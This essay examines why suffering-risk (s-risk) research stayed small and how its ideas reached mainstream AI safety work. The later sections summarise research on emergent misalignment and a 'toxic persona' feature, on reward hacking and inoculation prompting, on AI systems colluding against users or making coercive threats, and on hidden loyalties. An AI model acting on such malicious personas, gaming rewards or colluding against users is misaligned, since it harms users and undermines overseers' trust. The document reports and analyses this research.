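Surveys suggest that most people give suffering somewhat more weight than happiness, so a shortage of people with the required values probably doesn't explain why the field stayed small. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some as happy as if they were falling in love and the rest as unhappy as if someone were torturing them. On average, participants wanted about 76 percent to be happy, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one, before they thought it better for the world to exist than not.

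Participants may simply have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love, so in a second experiment the researchers described a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with ±1 as a very mild feeling. The last column of the table shows what someone who counts happiness and suffering equally would answer if "extremely" means 100 and "mildly" means 1.

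| People in the imagined world | Happy share participants wanted | Happy share needed if both count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy or extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly happy or mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |
| Mildly happy or extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| Extremely happy or mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |

In the third row, participants asked for less happiness than equal weighting requires, and in the fourth row they asked for far more. The four averages roughly fit an exchange rate of two or three to one, but only if extreme feelings are less than twice as intense as mild ones. Participants seem to have cared about suffering without paying much attention to how bad it was, whereas the case for prioritising s-risks relies heavily on intensity and scale.

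People do respond to scale when they consider unhappy populations. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), draws on another experiment from the same study. Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but on average they preferred 1 billion to 10 billion. When the populations were unhappy, they always preferred the smaller one, and more strongly as the numbers rose. CRS infers that the public cares more about preventing huge miserable populations than about creating huge happy ones. It concedes that nobody has tested astronomical numbers and that some participants may have been worried about overpopulation, although the researchers told them to assume there was none.

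Such values may not be strong enough to favour work on s-risks. In the earlier comparison of two projects, the s-risk project did more good only if the bad future was about eight times as bad as the good one was good. If the bad future contains as much suffering as the good one contains happiness, and suffering counts three times as much as happiness, preventing extinction still does more than twice as much good. But when Caviola's team asked 172 people in a pilot study what ratio of happy to unhappy lives would make them press a button to create a new world, the average answer was about 100 to 1. At that ratio, the s-risk project does far more good.

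The answer depends on how researchers word the question. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics* also finds the public's views inconsistent, since people weigh suffering more heavily than happiness but think it good to create neutral lives. *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, an outside assessment of the study, suggests asking people again after they have considered what their answers imply.

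The public's values are only indirect evidence, because the field recruits mainly from effective altruists. Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, reported that effective altruists rated global poverty and AI risk highest in 2022, closely followed by biosecurity. By 2024, animal welfare was among the highest-rated causes for the first time, according to *EA Survey 2024*. S-risks seem not to have been rated separately, and such a rating might not reveal much, because at least half of respondents thought that every cause on the list deserved significant resources, as *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports.

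Many effective altruists want to reduce suffering, but they choose to help farmed animals rather than work on the distant future. The rise of animal welfare therefore counts against the idea that effective altruists don't care enough about suffering.

People may ignore s-risks because of their beliefs about the future. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* separates how a person weighs happiness against suffering from how much of each they expect. Someone can give suffering great weight and still ignore s-risks because they seem too unlikely. 80,000 Hours, for example, focuses more on extinction partly because it thinks outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely. A survey of values would not detect this disagreement because it is about facts.

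### Does alignment research already cover it?

Some people who worry about terrible futures may work on alignment because they think it will also prevent s-risks. One such person commented on *Why are we so complacent about AI hell*, a forum discussion about the neglect of s-risks. They called s-risks their second-highest priority and said that a good part of their existing work would help.

Gloor has heard people say that separate s-risk work is unnecessary because alignment already reduces the danger. He disagrees, since people who expect alignment to fail can still influence what kind of misaligned AI emerges. For example, they could try to keep malevolent instincts out of it or train early systems not to model distant superintelligences.

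But Gloor also thinks that alignment researchers are the best people to do this, because they understand how companies design and train advanced systems. He and the others who started the field chose it before they knew whether anyone could prevent s-risks, because s-risks would be overwhelmingly bad by their values. Most had not specialised in the technical skills that now seem most useful. Gloor therefore asked alignment researchers interested in strategy to look out for promising measures against s-risks. If they do, they will reduce s-risks without making the field look bigger.

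Others expect AI systems to solve the problem themselves. In the forum discussion, one participant argued that if there were a way for all intelligent agents to avoid conflict, they would find it without human help. Another replied that some rational systems would still fight by default, so it matters which systems people build.

The growth of AI safety fits this explanation, because people worried about AI had far more alignment jobs to choose from each year. But they may have taken those jobs for other reasons, such as a greater fear of extinction, and nobody seems to have asked them why.

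### Not knowing what would help

If nobody can tell which measures reduce s-risks, people who share the field's values should hesitate to join it, and some who have joined should leave. Clifton resigned as CLR's director for this reason, and most of CLR's conceptual researchers had come to share his doubts. His resignation is unusually direct evidence that such doubts drive people away, because he gave his reasons in public and had a strong incentive to believe in the work.

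80,000 Hours rates s-risks "sometimes recommended", the same rating it gives malevolent actors, because it knows of fewer good opportunities to work on them than on its top problems. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* places s-risks among the "emerging priorities", which it describes as more speculative issues that could become critical as AI develops.

80,000 Hours says in *Our list of the most pressing world problems* that it is relatively open to problems where it is very unclear what to do, or even whether working on them has much effect. It still ranks s-risks below its top problems, so this rating reflects more than a general dislike of uncertainty.

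Gloor explains why s-risks are harder to prevent than other AI risks. People have to foresee both how someone will build transformative AI and what will happen afterwards, and he sees "only the brittlest of reasons" to think that this could work. He still considers the problem tractable because someone who shapes an AI's lasting goals doesn't have to predict every situation it will face.

He also points out that useful alignment work was difficult until it became clear that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, could lead fairly directly to human-level systems. S-risk research may likewise become easier once people know more about transformative AI. CLR's current staff are some evidence for this, since four of its six researchers run experiments on language models, where they can see results within weeks or months.

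People outside research often have no obvious way to contribute. One participant in the forum discussion asked what a nurse who reads a book about AI is supposed to do, since another degree would take years and specialist organisations reject most applicants anyway. The person who started the discussion had tried direct research, found the feedback too slow to hold their attention, and then moved to improving how projects get funding.

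### Is the subject too unpleasant?

Distress at the subject probably doesn't explain why the field stayed small. The Center on Long-Term Risk received a record number of applications for its summer fellowship in 2025, and effective altruists have become keener on animal welfare, although it also requires them to think about terrible suffering, in factory farms.

The applications are imperfect evidence, because people who can't bear the subject never apply and some applicants may have wanted experience in AI safety more than a career in s-risks. Still, CLR took only four fellows that year, so a lack of willing people did not keep the group small.

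Another suggestion in the forum discussion was that gloomy topics may put off the technology founders who finance much of this work, because they prefer ambitious, exciting projects. Nobody there offered evidence for this. The person who started the discussion replied that s-risk research mostly consists of papers and game theory simulations, which make it easy to forget the suffering.

Some readers seem to find the subject too abstract rather than too sad. A 16-year-old in the same discussion had tried essays by Tomasik, Vinding and Baumann and from both organisations, but found them too hard and theoretical. He also struggled to imagine how an AI could suffer.

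### Did the organisations keep it small?

CLR has been cautious about publicity. CRS promoted the subject more freely and gave away thousands of books, but it had three staff until late 2025. This comparison doesn't show whether CLR's caution was the main reason the field stayed small, because CRS had little money to hire the people its books might have attracted.

Others also did little to promote s-risks. The 80,000 Hours topic archive on s-risks has only 11 items, compared with 29 in its archive on power-seeking AI. Nine of the 11 are podcast episodes, and none has the term in its title.

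CLR also limited its own intake. The table shows how many summer fellows it lists for each year.

| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 8 |

The fellowship has never been as large as it was in 2021, even though interest in AI safety has since grown enormously. By 2025 CLR had far more applicants than places, so more publicity would mainly have led to more rejections. Publicity might have made a bigger difference in earlier years, when fewer people had heard of the subject.

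### Money and experienced staff

A lack of money probably does not fully explain why the field stayed small. CLR cut its plans during the 2023 funding shortfall, but by the end of 2024 it had more than a year's reserves and was still losing people. Money is more clearly a limit for the Center for Reducing Suffering, which relies on individual donors.

CLR has lacked experienced people more than money. That shortage limited its community building and probably also the number of fellows it could mentor well in 2025.

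Departures do lasting damage to a small group. Suppose six experienced researchers each train one newcomer a year, and half of the newcomers stay. The group grows to nine in the first year. If three of the experienced researchers leave that year, the group is back to six, half of them beginners.

CLR has kept few of the people it trained. Of the 57 fellows from 2020 to 2025, three are now on its staff and two are research affiliates. A fellowship can also prepare people for useful work elsewhere, so low retention is not necessarily a failure.

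### People who count as something else

Some people may have kept working on the same problems under another name. If so, former s-risk researchers and their topics should appear in neighbouring fields. Oesterheld worked at CLR until 2018 and is now assistant director of a cooperative AI laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. Kokotajlo mostly forecasts the future of AI, though he still works with CLR colleagues on commitment races. Whether either belongs among the "fewer than 50" depends on what counts as working explicitly on s-risks.

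80,000 Hours has separate entries for extreme power concentration, the moral status of digital minds and catastrophic misuse of AI, all of which overlap with s-risks. If only 5 percent of the 1,100 full-time equivalents in AI safety did work that substantially reduced s-risks, that would add 55 full-time equivalents, more than the total in the 2022 estimate.

Nobody knows what share of the work in related areas helps reduce s-risks, and it is easy to overestimate. 80,000 Hours warns that only some of this work is likely to be among the best ways to reduce them. For example, research that stops AI systems from colluding against their users may do nothing to prevent two hostile systems from carrying out threats against each other.

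### Which explanations have the most support

The ranking below treats money and experienced staff separately, because the evidence for them differs so much.

| Explanation | Support | Does it explain the lack of growth since 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what would help | Strong | Yes, doubts at CLR grew in this period |
| Experienced staff were scarce | Strong for CLR | Yes, especially from 2023 |
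| People continued the work under other names | Moderate | Partly, since neighbouring fields had more jobs |
| Alignment seems to cover the problem | Moderate | Partly, for the same reason |
| The organisations limited promotion | Moderate for the early years, weak for 2025 | Partly, since CLR kept its intake small |
| Money was scarce | Weak for CLR, moderate for CRS | Only for a short time at CLR |
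| Few people hold the required values | Weak | No, there is no sign that values changed |
| The subject repels people | Weak | No |

Several of these explanations are hard to separate. The shortage of staff, for example, is partly a result of nobody being able to tell what would help. Clifton's resignation is evidence of that uncertainty, and it also made experienced staff scarcer. If he had been more confident about the work, CLR might have kept him and trained more people.

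A headcount doesn't record why someone moves from CLR to an alignment team. They may believe that alignment covers s-risks, want work with clearer results, or intend to continue the same research in a better-equipped place.

A simple lack of concern for suffering is a weak explanation, because moderate concern is common. But the much stronger concern that would make s-risks a priority even for someone who thinks them very unlikely may be rare. Surveys of the public can't distinguish a lack of such strong concern from a belief that the future will be good. A better test would be to ask people who know the arguments but chose other work how heavily they weigh suffering, how likely they think s-risks are, and whether they would have joined the field if they had seen something useful to do.

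## What mainstream AI safety took up

Several subjects that s-risk researchers studied early now attract far more people and money than the s-risk field. AI companies investigate malicious personas, foundations pay for research on how AI systems cooperate, and university researchers study whether an AI could suffer. But many people had their own reasons to care about these subjects, so the subjects' popularity does not show that s-risk researchers influenced anyone.

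### How to recognise influence

The best evidence that s-risk research influenced mainstream AI safety is an explicit link, such as outsiders citing an s-risk researcher, writing a paper with one, hiring one, or accepting money from an s-risk funder. Timing is weaker evidence. If CLR describes a danger and a company starts working on it four years later, the company may have read CLR's work or noticed the danger independently. Similarity alone doesn't show influence, since a company that tests its models for malice may just be afraid of bad publicity.

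A citation shows that people knew about earlier work, but they might have done the same thing without it. A grant mainly shows what the funder wanted. Macroscopic Ventures, which supports CLR, also paid for some of the projects below, so its grants are weak evidence that anyone else was convinced. The evidence is stronger when outsiders spend their own money or researchers' time.

People can also adopt an idea without sharing the original reason for it. For example, someone who makes AI systems better at bargaining may reduce s-risks without having heard of them.

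### The workshops of 2019

EAF ran three research workshops on s-risks from AI in 2019. Junior researchers met in Berlin in March, and a mixed group met near London in November. The May workshop, near San Francisco, included researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI. EAF called it "Preventing disvalue from AI", a title that avoided the word "suffering", as CLR's new name did a year later.

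Participants rated the content 4.3 out of 5. EAF wrote that its workshops had informed some participants' later work and had led several researchers to become more involved in the subject, but it did not name them or say what they went on to do. The guest list therefore shows who took part in the discussion, but not whether DeepMind, OpenAI or MIRI adopted anything from it.

The effect on the hosts is clearer, because EAF credited the workshops with improving its priorities and helping it develop the research agenda on conflict that it began publishing that December.

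### Cooperation between AI systems

The largest investment went into cooperative AI, research on how AI systems can work well with each other and with people. In 2021 Macroscopic, then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, a new charity for this research. An early page on the foundation's website lists Donnelly, a co-founder of Macroscopic, as a prospective trustee, along with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Neither is on the current board, which includes two researchers from Google DeepMind, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, and Clifton, CLR's former director.

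The Cooperative AI Foundation describes its mission as improving the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI "for the benefit of all", and does not mention s-risks. Like CLR, it worries that an AI able to commit itself to a fair agreement could also commit itself to a coercive threat. It therefore prefers to support skills that help everyone over skills that are equally useful for manipulation. Clifton sits on its board, so a connection with CLR's work is plausible, though anyone who studies bargaining could notice the same problem.

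By 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation had found partners with their own funds. Its June announcement, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, offers researchers grants of up to $1 million each. ARIA is a British government research agency. The partners say they are concerned about a world where millions of AI agents belong to different owners and making each agent safe is not enough.

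Work on s-risks could fit their call. One of its four priority areas includes stress-testing the protocols that agents use to make commitments, which is close to the problem of commitment races. But a proposal to study why a simulated market of AI agents becomes volatile would fit just as well.

### Malicious personas and inoculation prompting

The clearest case of uptake by an AI company is OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) credit Betley's team with the discovery and build on it. Betley's team included Tan and Warncke of CLR. Nine OpenAI researchers worked on the follow-up.

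"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" showed that reinforcement learning, which companies rely on heavily, can also cause emergent misalignment. The paper also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

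This could be useful against s-risks even if nobody at OpenAI had them in mind. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring such features as an early warning, and a company that did so might catch a malicious persona before releasing the model. The motive they give in their introduction is more general: they want to understand how models apply what they have learned to new situations, because companies are giving models more autonomy.

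The motives researchers look for affect what they measure. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promotes something illegal or unethical. A wish for more power alone does not count. This definition is closer to CLR's concern than a general score for bad behaviour. But in one of their examples, a model trained on bad car advice tells a user who needs money to rob a bank. That answer counts as misaligned, although the model shows no interest in making anyone suffer.

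Inoculation prompting also spread quickly. In its review of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says that Anthropic found the method effective against reward hacking and the misalignment that results from it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) credits the method to CLR's researchers and to another team led by Wichers. The paper proposes a related technique that labels the kind of evaluation behind each training example instead of asking for the bad behaviour, and tests this technique in two small experiments.

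The shared credit weakens CLR's claim to have changed what others did. Tan and colleagues describe the other team's work as concurrent and mention a third group that tried a similar approach with reinforcement learning. Since several groups had the same idea at about the same time, it would almost certainly have appeared without any one of them.

The inoculation paper presents its method as a way to avoid unwanted side effects of finetuning, so its readers could not have picked up CLR's reason for doing the work either. CLR explained the connection with s-risks in its annual review, which few researchers outside the field are likely to read. The paper's acknowledgements do show some outside support, since Open Philanthropy, the Foresight Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation helped pay for the work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's grant is weaker evidence of outside interest, because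 Macroscopic funds both that foundation and CLR.

### Power grabs and malicious actors

Althaus and Baumann published their essay on malevolent leaders in 2020. Since then, the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power has become a prominent topic. The research nonprofit Forethought has made AI-enabled coups one of its main subjects. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) describes plans to help researchers detect "secret loyalties" in AI systems and to work with companies on safeguards against power grabs. Forethought has also advised companies on documents that specify how their models should behave.

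The timing is consistent with s-risk research having influenced the appeal, but the appeal mentions neither s-risks nor any organisation that works on them. Its two institutional endorsements come from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

People who have never thought about astronomical suffering have obvious reasons to fear a coup. The idea that someone might use AI to do harm is older and broader still. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of 272 AI experts, placed both the centralisation of power and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks among the five most severe risks of the next five years.

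Althaus and Baumann wanted to keep sadists and psychopaths away from power, so they concentrated on how to recognise them, whereas a safeguard against coups ideally stops everyone, including people who mean well. Such safeguards may be the better approach because they do not require a reliable test of character, but they do nothing about a sadist who wins power legally.

### Grants for AI welfare

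AI welfare is the study of whether AI systems have interests of their own and how people should treat them if they do. Macroscopic's funding directly links this field to work on suffering risks. When New York University (NYU) set up a permanent centre on the minds of animals and AI systems in 2024, it received $5 million from the Navigation Fund and $1 million from Macroscopic, then called Polaris Ventures. Washington Square News (2024), the university's student newspaper, described Polaris as investing in projects that build "compassion for all sentient beings".

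The two funders later joined Longview Philanthropy in supporting research and public education on digital sentience. Longview's Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work offers fellowships to scientists and people changing careers, and funds new organisations. Its aim is for digital beings, if they exist, to "flourish rather than suffer".

This is the closest any of these projects comes to giving s-risks as a reason. Preventing the suffering of digital minds is a central aim of s-risk research, but the announcement does not discuss astronomical numbers or the worst possible outcomes. It also mentions flourishing alongside the absence of suffering. Vinding fears that kindness towards digital minds will lead people to create too many of them, and anyone who shares that fear could not assume that all of this work will help.

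AI companies have also begun to address whether AI models might matter morally. In Anthropic's 2025 report on the abilities and risks of its Claude 4 models, 22 of the 123 pages were about this question. That shows real interest at a leading company, but it doesn't show where the interest came from.

### Requests that companies have yet to receive

Safe Pareto improvements are the idea that belongs most clearly to the s-risk field. They are also the idea companies have had the least chance to adopt, because CLR was still drafting its requests to companies at the end of 2025.

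The idea has spread further in universities, thanks to Oesterheld's work with Conitzer, who leads a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon and advises the Cooperative AI Foundation. A shared author, a hire and a grant from Macroscopic connect the s-risk field to mainstream research. These links are strong, but they all lead to one laboratory, and companies need not adopt a bargain just because it has been proven to benefit everyone.

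### Where s-risks appear by name

If s-risks had become a normal part of AI safety, introductions to the field would probably use the term. At least one textbook does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of the *AI Safety Atlas*, defines s-risks in almost the usual way and cites Althaus and Gloor, Baumann, and DiGiovanni. By the standard used here, this is clear influence, and the chapter took up the original reason for concern along with the term.

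The passage is only a short "optional note" in a chapter with long sections on misuse, misalignment and harm to society. Grey and Segerie give examples such as digital slavery and simulations that contain suffering beings, but they leave out threats between AI systems, which CLR considers one of the largest dangers. They also call s-risks a special class of existential risks, so a reader would not learn that s-risks could also occur in a flourishing civilisation.

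80,000 Hours covers s-risks at greater length, in a separate profile that recommends both s-risk organisations. It also connects s-risks to mainstream work, noting that research on cooperative AI can reduce them. EAF commented on some of 80,000 Hours' texts in 2019, so its influence there is easier to trace than its influence on AI companies.

Official assessments sort dangers differently. The broadest, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), had more than 100 expert contributors and advisers nominated by 29 countries. It divides emerging risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to Inside Privacy, a blog on privacy and technology law. An s-risk could fall into any of these categories, though they don't draw attention to s-risks. A sadist torturing digital minds would be malicious use, a near miss would be a malfunction, and an economy that runs on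 suffering programs would be a systemic risk.

The survey by Saeri and colleagues shows how a standard method can obscure s-risks. Experts rated 24 risks, including harm to the welfare of AI systems. The top level of their rating scale began at harms such as more than a million human deaths or $100 billion in losses. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, none of which directly included AI systems or animals as victims.

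The researchers told the experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights to AI systems. Many struggled with this, and some explained that their ratings reflected confusion about the question rather than a judgement about the risk's importance. Saeri and colleagues therefore left AI welfare out of their main chart. They acknowledge this limitation, and they used the best existing scale they could find. But a government that set its priorities from the chart would not see the risk. Even if digital minds had counted as victims, the scale's top level would have included both a disaster with a million victims and one with trillions.

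Organisations close to the field do not necessarily use the term either. It does not appear in the Cooperative AI Foundation's mission statement or 2026 funding call, Longview's announcement on digital sentience, or Forethought's appeal. The Cooperative AI Foundation and Longview omit it even though Macroscopic supports both projects. Macroscopic's own Idealist page does not use the term either, and refers instead to "societal long-term risks".

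Forethought also studies how to improve futures in which humanity survives, under the title *Better Futures*. In 2019, Beckstead had asked longtermists not to suggest that survival guarantees a nearly ideal future. The project does what he wanted, but that does not show that the agreement caused it. Forethought's questions for 2026 include whether liberal democracy is enough to reach a "near-best future" and whether to leave decisions to later generations. Answering these questions about how to get the best futures might also help avoid the worst ones, but someone who started from s-risks would probably ask about the worst futures first.

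### What would have happened anyway

Most of these subjects had other advocates. Researchers held the first workshop on cooperative AI at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2020, the year before Macroscopic announced its $15 million. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) recounts that he feared an explosion of artificial suffering. Daily Nous' *NYU Launches Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program* reported the start of the NYU programme in 2022, well before the $6 million endowment.

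The table compares the channels. The last column is a judgement, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the s-risk organisations.

| Subject | Best link to the s-risk field | Reason that outsiders give | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI | Founding grant, trustee | Safety of many interacting agents | Probably, but later and with less money |
| Emergent misalignment | Shared authors, citation | Understanding how models generalise | Probably, perhaps a little later |
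| Inoculation prompting | Citation | Preventing reward hacking | Almost certainly |
| Power grabs | None found | Preventing coups | Almost certainly |
| AI welfare | Grants | Letting digital beings flourish, not suffer | Yes, with less money |
| Safe Pareto improvements | Shared author, hire, grant | Better bargaining | Probably not for a long time |

The s-risk field seems to have made the greatest difference through funding. If other funders would have paid for 40 percent of the work supported by the $15 million commitment to cooperative AI, the commitment added $9 million worth of research, about three times what CLR spent in 2024. CLR has gained recognition among AI researchers for its papers, but at least one of its main results duplicated what others were finding at the time.

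Bringing an idea forward by a few months can still be valuable, but the value of CLR's speed depends on whether AI companies are about to make choices they cannot easily reverse. If a company trains a system in June that will shape all its successors, a method that arrives in November is too late to protect that system. In a slower field, a few months would hardly matter.

### Is influence under other names a success?

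On the view that reducing suffering matters and credit for it does not, the field has done well. Preventing a digital mind from suffering is just as valuable if the researcher responsible only wanted to prevent reward hacking. CLR planned for this by choosing problems that appeal to people with other values and a name without the word "suffering". Researchers at OpenAI might have paid less attention to emergent misalignment if it had reached them as a warning about astronomical suffering.

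Work that many people support for different reasons is also more stable than research that depends on one foundation. Google DeepMind, for example, has a commercial interest in AI agents that deal with each other reliably, and it would still have that interest if every s-risk funder lost its money.

The opposing view is that the purpose matters whenever people have to choose between projects. Suppose a fund for cooperative AI can pay for one of two projects. The first would prevent ordinary failures between AI agents that cause 500 units of harm. The second would lower the chance of a carried-out threat by 0.05 percentage points. If the fund counts only harm to humans, it might put the harm from a carried-out threat at 100,000 units. The second project would then prevent an expected 50 units of harm (0.0005 × 100,000), so the first is the better choice. If the fund also counts the suffering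 of digital minds, the harm might be 10 million units, and the second project would prevent an expected 5,000 units, ten times as much as the first.

Both projects belong to cooperative AI, but a funder unaware of s-risks would have no reason to look closely at the second. As a field grows and newcomers bring their own concerns, the share of its work that reduces s-risks may fall even if the total amount of that work rises.

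The second view seems stronger for research that has just begun to spread, because outsiders are still deciding what to measure. It is weaker for general safeguards, such as better security against power grabs, which work much the same whatever their designers intended. Preserving the original purpose does not necessarily require a large movement. For example, OpenAI's researchers tested their models with 44 questions, and someone who knew about s-risks could ask them to add a few in which the model chooses between more suffering and less, with nothing else to gain either way.
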